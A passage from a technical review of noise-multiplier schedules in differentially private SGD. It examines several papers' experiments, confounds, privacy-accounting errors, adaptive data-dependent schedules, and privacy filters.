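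The designer also has to fit the curve to the budget. One way is to choose σ₀ and k and train until the budget runs out. Another is to choose the number of epochs and solve for k, but this ties the steepness of the curve to the length of the run. Yu and colleagues solved for k with σ₀ = 10 and a total charge of ρ = 0.78125. For the exponential curve, their values of k imply these schedules:

| Epochs | σ under uniform noise | k | σ, first epoch → last |
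|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.4 | 0.0442 | 10 → 2.8 |
| 60 | 6.2 | 0.0138 | 10 → 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 0.0041 | 10 → 6.7 |

The noise multiplier falls by nearly three quarters over 30 epochs but by only a third over 100. Changing the run length while holding σ₀ fixed therefore also changes how steeply the multiplier falls.

### How much comes from stopping earlier

Yu and colleagues ran their main experiment on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to 60 numbers with a noisy principal component analysis (PCA) and fed these to a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Every schedule used a batch size of 600, a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping norm of 4 for each layer. The privacy budget was the privacy loss from 100 epochs at σ = 8, which converts to ε ≈ 6.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This excluded the PCA, which would have added only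 0.002 to ρ.

The falling schedules started at σ = 10 and stopped when the budget ran out. In the next table, the last column gives the accuracy of uniform noise over the same number of epochs:

| Schedule | Settings | Epochs | Last σ | Test accuracy | Uniform noise, same epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | σ = 8 | 100 | 8 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Time-based | k = 0.05 | 38 | 3.5 | 93.1% | 92.5% |
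| Exponential | k = 0.01 | 71 | 5.0 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Step | k = 0.6, P = 10 | 31 | 2.2 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Polynomial | k = 3, σ_end = 2, P = 100 | 44 | 3.5 | 93.2% | 92.9% |

The schedules finished 1.0 to 1.3 points ahead of the 100-epoch uniform run. Shortening the uniform run, which gives each epoch more of the privacy budget, recovered 0.6 to 1.0 of those points. That leaves 0.3 to 0.6 points attributable to dividing the budget unequally.

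Differences of this size are close to the random variation between runs. Uniform noise scored 92.5% over 38 epochs, 92.9% over 44 and 92.5% over 71, so the six extra epochs probably did not cause the rise from 92.5% to 92.9%. Yu and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times and found that the schedules consistently beat the 100-epoch baseline. This establishes the larger gap, between the schedules and that baseline, but it remains unclear how reliable the smaller one is.

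They then compared the four curves with uniform noise at matching lengths between 30 and 100 epochs, averaging five trials. Every curve beat uniform noise at every length, but no curve was clearly the best. Accuracy peaked at 50 or 60 epochs. At 100 epochs the curves did only slightly better than uniform noise, as expected given how flat they had become.

They also tested how steep the curve should be, fixing the run at 60 epochs, raising σ₀ from 7 to 20 and solving for the exponential rate each time. Under this budget, the multiplier falls from 7 to about 5.5 in the flattest schedule and from 20 to about 3.2 in the steepest, compared with 6.2 for uniform noise. Accuracy declined overall as σ₀ rose, so the steepest schedules were not the best. The decline was mild, which suggests that the exact shape matters little on this problem.

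Their search over k with σ₀ = 10 gave a best value of 0.2. This may be a misprint, because k = 0.2 would use up the privacy budget after ten epochs, while k = 0.02 would allow 49, close to the best training length in their other test.

The schedules appear to gain more in two smaller experiments, but the uniform baselines there are less informative. The first experiment used breast cancer records from 683 patients, 560 for training and 123 for testing. The baseline trained for 500 epochs with uniform noise at σ = 25, while the schedule followed an exponential curve starting from σ₀ = 30 with k = 0.001. The model trained with the schedule was about 3 percentage points more accurate, which is roughly four patients in the test set.

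The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on public images and trained only its last two layers privately. The exponential curve beat uniform noise by 2 points. But the uniform run used σ = 8 for 200 epochs, while the curve started at σ₀ = 6 and fell by only 0.1% per epoch. Such a curve uses up the same privacy budget after about 101 epochs, when σ is still 5.4. Uniform noise on that budget would have σ = 5.7 for 101 epochs. The two runs therefore differed mainly in length, so the 2-point gain is evidence for stopping earlier rather than for unequal noise.

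### A larger gain with more data

*Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* contains a more careful test on much smaller datasets. Hong and colleagues used 1,000 MNIST images and a second set containing only the digits 3 and 5. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units, again on 60 numbers per image, using all the data at every step. The budget matched the worked example, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, or ρ = 0.1963. They fixed the clipping norm at 4 and the learning rate at 0.1, a value taken from training without noise. They repeated every experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

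With 1,000 images, the noise is much larger than the gradient. The network has roughly 62,000 parameters, and a uniform run of 50 steps needs σ ≈ 11.3. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 11, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 4.

Hong and colleagues first measured the influence of each step's noise by retraining the network. The influence grew roughly exponentially towards the end of the run, as their theorem predicts, although a neural network does not provably meet the theorem's conditions. This is direct evidence that late noise harmed a real network more than early noise did, and it does not depend on any particular schedule outperforming another.

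Measuring the influence on the private images would use up privacy budget, so for the comparison they created a dataset of random Gaussian inputs, as large as the private one, and used it to choose how fast the exponential schedule should fall. They used the same synthetic data to choose the settings of the uniform schedule. They also searched run lengths between 50 and 150 steps for both methods, without counting the search against the privacy budget.

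On the images of 3s and 5s, the exponential schedule's advantage over uniform noise grew with the number of training images, in both training loss and test accuracy. This agrees with the ln N result, in which the benefit grows with the number of records. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Hong and colleagues write that unequal schedules help more with fewer samples and smaller budgets. They plotted the gain but gave no numerical values, so it is hard to compare with the few tenths of a point on full MNIST.

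The design has few of the usual faults. Both schedules used the same clipping norm, learning rate, accountant and tuning data. The search allowed no uniform run shorter than 50 steps, which could have favoured the varying schedule by forcing some uniform runs past their best length. That would matter most with the fewest records, but the varying schedule's advantage appeared with the most records. The learning rate is still a concern, because the best value for training without noise may not be the best for either private method.

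### When the clipping rule changes too

Later studies usually change how gradients are treated as well as the noise multiplier. *DP-SGD-Global-Adapt-V2-S* (Chilukoti, Hossen and colleagues, 2023) halved the noise variance every ten epochs over 100 epochs, so the multiplier ended at 1/23 of its starting value.

Their clipping rule has two thresholds. The first, c₀ = 1, caps the length of every scaled gradient and so fixes the sensitivity. The second, z, starts at 3 and also falls in steps. The rule multiplies a gradient shorter than z by c₀/z and scales a longer one to a length below c₀. A gradient of length 0.5 enters the sum with length 0.17 at the start of training, but the rule can stretch it to almost 1 once z has dropped below 0.5. Because the sensitivity stays at 1, lowering z strengthens the signal relative to the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee. Any gain over ordinary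 DP-SGD therefore combines this effect with that of the falling noise multiplier.

The method's reported improvements at ε = 1 are 0.98%, 0.68% and 4.01% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. (CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photograph.) These are relative increases. In percentage points of accuracy, the gains over DP-SGD are 0.96, 0.65 and 3.08. Chilukoti and colleagues also tried two gentler schedules inside the same method. The one they call linear shrinks the variance by 1% per epoch, so it belongs to the exponential family, and the other is time-based:

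| Dataset, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, constant noise | Linear | Time-based | Step | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.02% | 97.81% | 97.86% | 98.98% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.30% | 94.25% | 94.28% | 94.95% | 95.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.75% | 76.67% | 76.73% | 79.83% | 80.42% |

On CIFAR-100, the step schedule is more accurate at ε = 1 than DP-SGD is at ε = 8. Neither of the gentler schedules beat DP-SGD by more than 0.02 points on any of the three datasets at any of the five privacy budgets.

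The accounting probably explains this. Chilukoti and colleagues used truncated concentrated differential privacy, a variant of zCDP that imposes its condition only up to a maximum order and can therefore account for the privacy gained by sampling. Under their rule, a batch drawn with probability p adds 13p²/(2σ²) to the privacy loss. But their formula for the whole run adds this amount only once per epoch, although the algorithm adds noise at every batch. With 60,000 images and batches of 64, an epoch has about 938 batches, so the formula counts only one of them.

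For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula allows a constant noise multiplier of σ = 0.19 over 100 epochs on MNIST. The central-limit formula, applied to every batch, requires about 1.4. At σ = 0.19, a batch that contains a person's record practically reveals it.

The step schedule has a further discrepancy. By the same formula, a variance that halves every ten epochs has to start from a multiplier of about 1.9, but Chilukoti and colleagues list 0.1916, a tenth of that. They also describe the schedule as starting slightly above the constant level and then dropping quickly, which fits the smaller number. Even by their own formula, a run with those multipliers uses about 100 times as much budget as constant noise. Their test of other step lengths also suggests that the listed multipliers add too little noise. With steps of 50 epochs, the listed multiplier is 0.0046 and MNIST accuracy is 99.32%, almost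 equal to training without noise.

So the large gains do not come from comparing two schedules at equal privacy. The gentler schedules fit the formula, but they also provide little evidence about unequal noise, because they use the new clipping rule and noise multipliers too small to protect privacy.

The tuning also favoured the new method. Chilukoti and colleagues chose the batch size, optimiser and learning-rate schedule by the step method's accuracy on MNIST, then used these settings for every method. With a batch size of 64, the step method reached 99.00%, compared with about 97.95% for both 32 and 128. They report no repeated runs and no accounting for the privacy loss from the search.

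Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dyn-D2P*, lowered both the clipping norm and the multiplier in decentralised learning, where each node trains on its own data and exchanges models with its neighbours without a central server. At step k of K, the clipping norm C_k and the step's Gaussian privacy parameter μ_k are

C_k = C_0·ρ_c^(−k/K) and μ_k = μ_0·ρ_μ^(k/K)

where ρ_c and ρ_μ are constants above 1 (they are rates of change, not zCDP charges). The noise multiplier is 1/μ_k, which makes it another exponential curve, and the absolute noise is C_k/μ_k. If both constants are 2, the clipping norm and the multiplier each halve over the run and the absolute noise falls to a quarter.

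Zhu and colleagues report higher accuracy than with constant noise at the same total privacy budget, especially when the budget is strict. Their method also lowers the clipping norm, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The lower clipping norm may have helped by itself. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four nodes, the gradients eventually became shorter than a constant clipping norm, which from then on only kept the noise high.

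Their case for using little of the privacy budget early rests partly on earlier findings that gradients leak more about the data at the start of training. An (ε, δ) guarantee does not take this into account, because it bounds the worst-case privacy loss at every step. They also argue that large early noise helps the model escape saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. In Biccari and Song's analysis, the same curvature is a reason for *less* early noise, since later updates amplify it. One argument is about escaping a bad region and the other is about staying close to the noiseless run, and accuracy figures for a complete method are not enough to choose between them.

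D2P2-SGD, the method in *Balancing Utility and Privacy*, combines noise variance proportional to 1/k with automatic clipping and a random projection that compresses the gradient. Any of these could contribute to its results, so isolating the schedule's effect would require runs that change one component at a time.

### A multiplier that rises

*Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (Huang and Xie, 2025) raises the noise multiplier during training instead of lowering it. Its abstract describes a decaying mechanism for the noise, but in its algorithm only the clipping norm falls. Huang and Xie trained a classifier on HAM10000, which contains 10,015 images of skin lesions, mostly harmless moles, in seven classes.

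The algorithm divides training into n phases. Each phase's multiplier is β times that of the next phase, and its length is γ times the next phase's length. (This γ is unrelated to the contraction factor.) With the preferred values, n = 3, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the multipliers are in the ratio 0.64 : 0.8 : 1. At high noise, the first 30% of the steps use about 45% of the budget. The clipping norm starts high, so the absolute noise rises or falls depending on how quickly the norm comes down. The absolute noise would stay constant if the norm shrank by a fifth from each phase to the next.

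Huang and Xie's reasoning starts from the rare classes. Under ordinary DP-SGD, accuracy on a minority class climbed steeply at the beginning and then levelled off, while accuracy on the majority class was high almost from the start. They concluded that noisy early steps can trap the model in a solution that serves the majority. They used a Rényi accountant for every method, with δ = 10⁻³:

| Method | Multiplier | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
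|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Constant | 78.53% | 79.63% | 80.53% |
| Auto-DPSGD-L | Falls each epoch | 79.28% | 80.03% | 80.23% |
| Auto-DPSGD-S | Falls in steps | 79.68% | 80.33% | 81.18% |
| New method | Rises in steps | 80.68% | 81.03% | 81.98% |

The gain of 2.15 points at ε = 3 reported in the abstract is over plain DP-SGD. The gain over the better of the two decreasing schedules is 1.00 point at ε = 3, 0.70 at ε = 8 and 0.80 at ε = 16.

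In this table, noise multipliers that rise or fall in steps both beat a constant multiplier at every budget. The simplest explanation is that something other than the direction of the schedule helped. All three adaptive methods also change the clipping norm, which matters a lot on unbalanced data because clipping shortens the long gradients that rare classes tend to produce.

Chance is another possible explanation. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 2,003 images, a fifth of the data, so one percentage point would be about 20 images and the sampling error of each accuracy about 0.9 points. Huang and Xie report no repeated runs. At ε = 3, the new method's accuracy fell from 80.63% with three phases to 79.13% with four, a larger difference than its lead over the next-best method. Its accuracy also peaked at two values of γ, 0.3 and 0.9. Huang and Xie attribute this to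 a short first phase with very little noise helping as much as a long one with moderate noise, but random variation could also produce this pattern.

They chose n, β and γ by accuracy on HAM10000 itself and did not count the search against the privacy budget. The guarantee was also weak because δ was 10⁻³. The usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records, which is about 10⁻⁴ for this dataset of roughly 10,000 images.

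### The price of choosing a curve

Once the privacy budget is fixed, uniform noise has one free parameter, the length of the run. The exponential and time-based schedules have two, the step schedule three and the polynomial schedule four. Searching more settings makes it easier to find a good one, but also more likely that the best result is partly luck. If ten settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the ten will look 0.46 points better than it is, on average. That is as large as the gain that remained for Yu and colleagues' schedules after matching the number of epochs. Rerunning the winning setting with fresh random noise removes this bias. For a fair comparison, the uniform run also needs an equally wide search over its length and learning rate.

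The search also uses privacy budget. Yu and colleagues note that training k candidates on the private data and keeping the best can use up to k times the full budget. With five candidates, staying within the original budget would mean multiplying every σ by √5, or about 2.2. An unequal schedule would have to be very good to make up for the extra noise.

They describe a procedure that uses less of the privacy budget. The designer splits the data into k + 1 equal parts, trains one candidate on each of the first k parts and counts every model's errors on the last part. The designer then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εz/2) for a model with z errors. The selection satisfies ε-differential privacy and adds ε²/2 to the zCDP total, which at ε = 0.5 is 0.125, or 16% of their MNIST budget. But each candidate trains on only a fraction of the records, and the best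 schedule depends on the number of records, so the schedule that performs best on a sixth of the data may be the wrong one for all of it. Their reported budgets cover only the final training run, not the choice of decay rate.

Using synthetic data, as in Hong and colleagues' test, adds no privacy loss. But random inputs lack the structure of real images, so they may give a poor estimate of how fast the effect of noise on a network fades. A public dataset that resembles the private one would be a better guide where one exists.

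Even a well-tuned schedule tests only one guess about the influence weights. If it does worse than uniform noise, the principle may still be sound and the decay rate wrong. A better result supports unequal noise on that dataset but doesn't confirm the theory behind the schedule, since four quite different shapes finished within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy on MNIST. Accuracy is too coarse to distinguish these shapes, so measuring the influence of each step's noise directly, as Hong and colleagues did, is more informative.

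## Schedules chosen during training from the private data

The trainer could monitor the run and lower the noise when progress stalls. This schedule would adapt to a dataset on which gradients shrink sooner or later than expected, and nobody would have to choose a decay rate in advance.

Training progress depends on the private data, so a noise schedule that responds to progress can leak information. If the trainer halves σ whenever the exact training accuracy fails to rise by one point, a single record can decide whether σ drops, and anyone who sees the updates can detect the drop from their spread. Adding up the privacy losses of the steps does not account for this leak. The trainer therefore has to decide from noisy measurements and count their privacy loss against the same budget. Some methods avoid new measurements by using noisy gradients that the run has already released. Even then,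 the privacy loss of each step depends on the data, so the earlier proof that the losses add up does not apply.

### Lee and Kifer's algorithm

Lee and Kifer convert the total (ε, δ) into a zCDP budget and deduct every use of the data from it. One round runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient on all the records, clip each record's gradient, add them up and add Gaussian noise. The current gradient charge sets the size of the noise. Rescale the result to length 1.
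2. Take 20 candidate step sizes, evenly spaced from 0 up to a maximum, and compute the total loss that the model would have after each step. Cap each record's loss at a fixed value.
3. Add Laplace noise (random noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian) to each total and pick the candidate with the smallest noisy total. This test releases only the winner, so its charge does not grow with the number of candidates.
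4. If the winner is above 0, take that step, provided some budget is left, and start a new round.
5. If the winner is 0, no step appeared to lower the loss, probably because noise spoiled the direction. Raise the gradient charge by a fixed percentage, measure the gradient again, merge the two measurements and return to step 2, paying for another test.

The privacy budget spent on each gradient never decreases, so the noise drops in stages, as in the fixed step schedule, but the timing of the drops depends on the data. The run ends when the total budget is used up, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. Every ten rounds, the algorithm also resets the maximum step size to 1.1 times the largest recent step size. Steps can then shrink near the optimum, which further reduces the effect of late noise.

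### Why merging wastes no budget

Let Δ be the sensitivity of the summed gradient. A first measurement S with charge ρ_a has variance Δ²/(2ρ_a) in each coordinate. To reach the higher charge ρ_b, the algorithm takes a second measurement S′ with only the difference, ρ_b − ρ_a, so S′ has variance Δ²/(2(ρ_b − ρ_a)). It then averages the two, weighting each by its charge:

Ŝ = (ρ_a S + (ρ_b − ρ_a) S′) / ρ_b

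The two noises are independent, so the variance of Ŝ is

[ρ_a²·Δ²/(2ρ_a) + (ρ_b − ρ_a)²·Δ²/(2(ρ_b − ρ_a))] / ρ_b² = Δ²/(2ρ_b)

The merged gradient has the same variance and uses the same total privacy budget as a single measurement with budget ρ_b. For example, suppose the first measurement had σ = 20, which uses a budget of 0.00125, and the algorithm raises that budget by half. The second measurement then needs only σ = 28.3, and the merged gradient has σ = 16.3. Discarding the first measurement and starting again at σ = 16.3 would have used 67% more budget in total.

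The merging calculation needs the first measurement at its original scale, but the printed algorithm has already rescaled it to length 1, so an implementation has to keep a copy of the original. The formula also treats the noise in the first measurement as an ordinary draw, but the algorithm merges only after a rejection, and rejected gradients are more likely than average to point the wrong way. The merged gradient is therefore somewhat worse than the formula implies.

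### What the test costs and what it can detect

Merging does not recover the privacy budget used by the tests. Lee and Kifer start the gradient and the test at the same ε, the total divided by 120. If both convert to charges by the rule ε²/2, each test uses as much of the budget as a gradient, so the tests take half of what is used before the first raise. Without tests, the same number of steps could have had half the noise variance. However, the tests provide a step size for every round, which would otherwise need tuning.

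The test is also noisy. With each record's loss capped at 3, the Laplace noise on the total loss has a typical size of 360/ε. On the Adult census data, with about 39,000 training records, that is 0.009 per record at ε = 1 and 0.09 at ε = 0.1. In Lee and Kifer's example run on the same data, the first update lowered the average loss by 0.157, while the last three lowered it by an average of 0.002 each. The test can therefore rule out a seriously harmful step, but late in the run it cannot distinguish a small improvement from none. If all 20 candidates lie within the noise, it picks 0 by chance about once in 20 rounds, so some of the raises come at random.

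### Results against earlier methods

Lee and Kifer trained logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) on five datasets. Four had between 38,000 and 49,000 records: Adult, two other census extracts and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. The fifth, KDDCup99, had 4.9 million records of simulated network traffic. They set δ to 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹² for KDDCup99, and averaged results over 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. They compared their method with objective perturbation, output perturbation, a genetic algorithm, two versions of private SGD with uniform noise, a model without privacy, and a rule that always guesses the more common class.

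In logistic regression at ε = 0.05, the adaptive algorithm beat every private competitor except on the bank data. Above ε = 0.8, uniform private SGD with the moments accountant beat everything else. The SVM on the bank data was unstable, with lower accuracy at ε = 0.4 than at ε = 0.1, although its loss kept falling as the privacy budget grew. Lee and Kifer plotted these results without giving numerical values.

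Lee and Kifer's win at small ε is weak evidence that unequal noise helps. They found that with δ = 10⁻⁸ the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 0.5756 for a single SGD step, which made private SGD impractical at strict budgets. The ε from an accountant of this kind is at least ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), where α is the highest order it checks. For α = 33 this minimum is 0.5756, so the barrier almost certainly came from the list of orders in the software, and adding higher orders would have lowered it. The competing algorithms also differed from theirs in batch size and step-size rule, and Lee and Kifer did not run their algorithm with a constant privacy budget for each gradient. They did vary the size of each increase in that budget, but above 20% the size made almost no difference.

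### Lowering the noise when accuracy stalls

Yu and colleagues used a simpler signal, accuracy on a validation set excluded from the gradient computation. Their rule averages validation accuracy over the last m epochs and compares it at regular intervals with the previous average. If the gain is below a threshold, σ shrinks by a factor k. Without the averaging, a chance dip in accuracy would trigger a drop in σ and waste budget.

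On MNIST they started at σ = 10, averaged over five epochs, checked every ten, and multiplied σ by 0.7 when accuracy had risen by less than one point. The run lasted 64 epochs. They report the first three noise levels, and the rule implies the fourth:

| σ | Epochs | Charge | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 0.145 | 19% |
| 7 | 20 | 0.204 | 26% |
| 4.9 | 10 | 0.208 | 27% |
| 3.4 | 5 | 0.212 | 27% |

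The rule reached a test accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 92.6% for uniform noise over the same 64 epochs and between 92.9% and 93.2% for the four fixed curves, so choosing the schedule from the data had no advantage over fixing it in advance on this problem. On the breast cancer data, the rule beat uniform noise by about 1.8 points, compared with 3 for the exponential curve. On CIFAR-10 it gained 4 points, twice the exponential curve's gain, but the baseline was the same 200-epoch uniform run, so run length may again explain part of the difference.

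Yu and colleagues assume that the validation set is public and comes from the same distribution as the private data, in which case the validation signal uses no privacy budget. In their MNIST experiment, however, they took the 5,000 validation images from the training set, so the reported budget covers only the other 55,000.

A trainer without public data could still use a held-out part of the private data, with only a small drawback. A validation record affects only the accuracy counts, and a training record affects only the gradients, so the privacy loss of the whole run is the larger of the two losses rather than their sum. One person's record changes a count of correct answers by at most 1. If the full MNIST privacy budget of 0.78125 is spread over 64 counts, each count needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 6.4 images, well below the one-point threshold of 50 images.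 The main drawback is that the gradients cannot use the 8% of the images held out for validation.

*Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) raises σ while learning is fast, to save privacy budget, and lowers it when learning slows. Every ten epochs, the trainer counts correct answers on the training images and adds noise with standard deviation 100 to the count. Each count uses some of the budget. If the count has risen by at least 300, σ goes up by 0.1. Otherwise σ goes down by 0.1, but never below its starting value of 1.

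On CIFAR-10, with a network trained from scratch, five runs with adaptive noise averaged 57.22% accuracy against 54.58% for constant noise, and the worst adaptive run beat the best constant one. Applying the same rule to the batch size instead of σ gave 55.56%. By the central-limit formula, 30 of the noisy counts used to choose the schedule take less than 0.2% of the privacy budget. The threshold is less strict than Lécuyer suggests, because the difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 141. With no real progress, the noise alone would exceed the threshold of 300 about 2% of the time.

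Longer training is another possible source of the gain. The adaptive runs lasted up to three times as many epochs as the baseline and took up to 15 hours instead of 3.5. A constant σ of about 1.5 would also have allowed three times as many epochs within the same privacy budget, but Lécuyer did not report such a run.

### Line search on sampled batches

Lee and Kifer's algorithm reads the whole dataset in every round, except on KDDCup99. Chen and Lee (2020), in *Stochastic Adaptive Line Search for Differentially Private Optimization*, adapted the idea to random batches with subsampling amplification. After computing a noisy gradient g̃, their algorithm tries a large learning rate η and checks whether the step lowers the batch loss by at least ½η‖g̃‖². If not, it reduces η by a fifth and tries again.

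Counting the privacy loss of each attempt separately would use up a lot of the privacy budget. The sparse vector technique avoids this by adding noise to each comparison and, once, to the threshold. The total privacy loss up to the first success then doesn't depend on how many failures come before it.

If every attempt fails, the cause could be a bad gradient or a bad search. The algorithm draws a new batch, measures a second noisy gradient at the same point and computes the angle between the two. If the angle is wide relative to the recent average, noise dominates, and the algorithm raises the gradient's privacy budget by 30%. If the angle is below half the average, the gradients point in similar directions, and the search gets the extra budget instead. The algorithm averages the two gradients either way. The angle is a crude signal because two vectors of pure noise are more than 90° apart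 only half the time, so the rule can miss about half of the cases in which the gradient carries no signal.

Chen and Lee tested logistic regression and SVMs on the same four smaller datasets as Lee and Kifer, with δ = 10⁻⁸ and batches of a tenth of the data. Their methods beat the other private methods in most cases, though a version of output perturbation did better on the bank data. They also built a full-batch version that raises the privacy budget for gradients by the same rule as Lee and Kifer's algorithm, and it still outperformed that algorithm. They credit the line search for the improvement, so this result is not evidence about noise allocation.

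Chen and Lee isolated the effect of the budget allocation in one test on the Adult dataset. They kept the rest of the algorithm unchanged and compared never raising the budget after a failed search, always raising it, and raising it according to the angle. The angle rule did best, but they plotted the results without giving numbers.

For neural networks, Chen and Lee kept the privacy budget for each step constant, because raising it over thousands of steps would exhaust the total budget too soon. Each step used 10% of its budget to search for a step size and 90% for the gradient, which raises the gradient's noise variance by 11%. The method learned in fewer iterations than private SGD and private Adam on CIFAR-10 and with convolutional networks on two sets of grey-scale images. With fully connected networks, it reached a similar final accuracy sooner. These results concern only the choice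 of step size, and Chen and Lee suggest that constant noise may have limited the final accuracy.

The accounting for the convex runs slightly understates the privacy loss. The gradient and the search use the same batch, but the printed algorithm reduces the privacy loss of each separately to account for sampling and adds the results, as if each had its own batch. By the central-limit formula, the error is negligible at the noise levels of those runs, but it would matter if σ were near 1.

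### Adding up charges that depend on the data

The adaptive composition proof, which shows that the privacy losses of successive steps add, allows later gradients, but not later noise levels, to depend on earlier outputs. It needs the same bound on the second step, e^((α−1)αρ₂), for every first output y₁. If the trainer picks σ₂ based on y₁, then ρ₂ varies with y₁, and so does the bound.

A privacy filter blocks any step that would push the running privacy total above a cap ρ set before training. This keeps ρ₂ at or below ρ − ρ₁ for every value of y₁, so e^((α−1)α(ρ−ρ₁)) bounds the second step and does not depend on y₁. Multiplying by the first step's bound gives e^((α−1)αρ), the guarantee for a fixed schedule with the same total. For longer runs, the proof applies the same argument from the last step backwards.

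Feldman and Zrnic's *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) proved this result for Rényi accounting, and Lécuyer gave a direct proof along these lines. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), by Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, derived a filter for an approximate form of zCDP. These proofs came after the first algorithms that needed them. Lee and Kifer cited the ordinary composition rule. Yu and colleagues knew that a standard composition theorem for (ε, δ) fails when the data influence the privacy parameters, but argued that adding zCDP parameters would remain valid.

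*Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proved that the exact accounting rule for full-batch Gaussian steps, which adds up 1/σ_t², holds unchanged when the noise is chosen during training. Sampled batches are harder to account for. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the Gaussian parameter of a sampled step is 1/σ at any sampling rate, so the Gaussian filter does not capture any of the privacy benefit of sampling.

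Regehr and colleagues proved that stopping when a numerical accountant's total reaches the privacy budget is not safe in general. Suppose the second step can be one of two kinds, one that often leaks a little and another that occasionally leaks a lot. Each kind, combined with the first step, stays within the budget. But an adversary who sees the first output can pick whichever kind does more damage given what has already leaked, and the resulting mixture can exceed the budget. The stopping rule is safe for every budget only if any two combinations of the allowed steps can be ranked, with one at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Gaussian steps satisfy this condition, but steps with a pure ε guarantee do not. If each step's privacy loss is the same in both directions, ε and δ grow by at most a factor of order log k over k steps, but this bound is far too loose for planning a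 training run.

Rényi accounting therefore remains the standard choice for sampled runs with data-dependent noise, and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) calls it the current state of the art. In Koskela and Honkela's tests, their numerical method allowed about 1.5 times as many steps as a Rényi accountant, but a trainer who sets σ from the private data loses that advantage. Regehr and colleagues designed a filter that tracks the budget remaining after each step. For many small pure-ε queries, it eventually permits as many as a fixed plan would. They expect similar filters for private machine learning to be possible.

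*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned controller to set the clipping norms and the noise while fine-tuning language models. The controller bases its decisions only on outputs that the run has already released, so making them adds no further privacy loss. Bounding the total privacy loss still requires a privacy filter that is valid for sampled steps, because the controller's choices change the privacy loss of each step.

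A filter also commits the trainer to the whole cap, even if training stops early. A privacy odometer gives a running total that stays valid whenever the trainer stops, though the bound is somewhat looser. When Lécuyer fine-tuned an image network, stopping at epoch 20 gave ε = 4.7 under the odometer, compared with 5.76 for the planned 50 epochs. In a second test, σ started at 2 and fell by 0.1 after each epoch that brought no clear improvement. The network reached 80% accuracy at ε = 1.45, compared with 3.24 at a constant σ of 1. Lécuyer did not test a constant σ of 2, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction in ε came from the falling schedule and how much from the higher starting noise.

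### When choosing pays for itself

The trainer can also use the private data once, before training, to select a complete schedule. Biccari and Song proved that if the selection uses ρ_sel of the privacy budget and training with any schedule it can return uses at most ρ_max, the two together use at most ρ_sel + ρ_max. With a fixed total budget, using a fraction f for selection therefore multiplies the noise variance of every step by 1/(1 − f).

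In the convergence bound with γ = 0.9, the best schedule's noise term was 38% of the uniform schedule's over 100 steps, so a selector that found the best schedule could use up to 62% of the budget before uniform noise did better. Over 10 steps the noise term was 98% of the uniform one, and the selector could use only 2%. A schedule guessed without the data is a more relevant comparison than uniform noise. The two-level schedule from the worked example reduced the noise term to 74% of the uniform one, which lowers the 100-step limit from 62% to about half of the budget. All of these limits assume that the selector finds the best schedule exactly.

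The size of the dataset matters as much. Lécuyer's count was off by about 100 images, which is 0.2 points of accuracy on 50,000 images but 10 points on a set of 1,000, the size Hong and colleagues used. A count accurate to one point would use 2.5% of their privacy budget of ρ = 0.1963. Ten such counts would use a quarter of the budget and raise the noise variance of every gradient by a third.

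## Controlled comparisons that change only the allocation

Most published gains from noise schedules came with other changes, which a controlled comparison removes. Its two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, with the same clipping norm, learning rates and total privacy budget. They differ only in how they divide that budget among the steps.

The noise at step t is a standard Gaussian vector ξ_t multiplied by that step's absolute noise, so two schedules can also share every ξ_t and differ only in how they scale it. A lucky or unlucky draw then affects both runs in much the same way, so it takes far fewer runs to detect a small difference between schedules.

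Biccari and Song made such comparisons on four small training tasks. They scored each schedule by its tracking error, which requires a noise-free version of every run as a reference. The reference for the private data is not private, so they used it only to judge schedules they had already fixed.

### How the method finds a schedule

Biccari and Song optimise the schedule on public records before private training begins, which costs no budget. Each round of their algorithm has three stages:

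1. Simulate the whole noisy run on the public records with the current charges, repeating it for between 8 and 256 noise sequences depending on the task. Measure how far each final model lands from the noise-free one.
2. Work backwards through each simulated run to find how the final error responds to the charge of every step.
3. Move charge from the steps where it does little good to the steps where it does more.

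The second stage uses the same reasoning as training a neural network by backpropagation. Let p_t be the gradient of the final squared distance with respect to the model before step t. At the end of the run, p_T is twice the gap between the noisy and the noise-free model. Each earlier value follows from the next one,

p_t = A_tᵀ p_{t+1}

where A_t = I − η_tH_t as before, except that the algorithm evaluates the curvature H_t at the noisy model, not at the noise-free one. The noise of step t moves the model by −η_tΔ_tξ_t/√(2ρ_t), so the derivative of the final error with respect to the charge is

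h_t = η_tΔ_t(2ρ_t)^(−3/2) (p_{t+1}·ξ_t)

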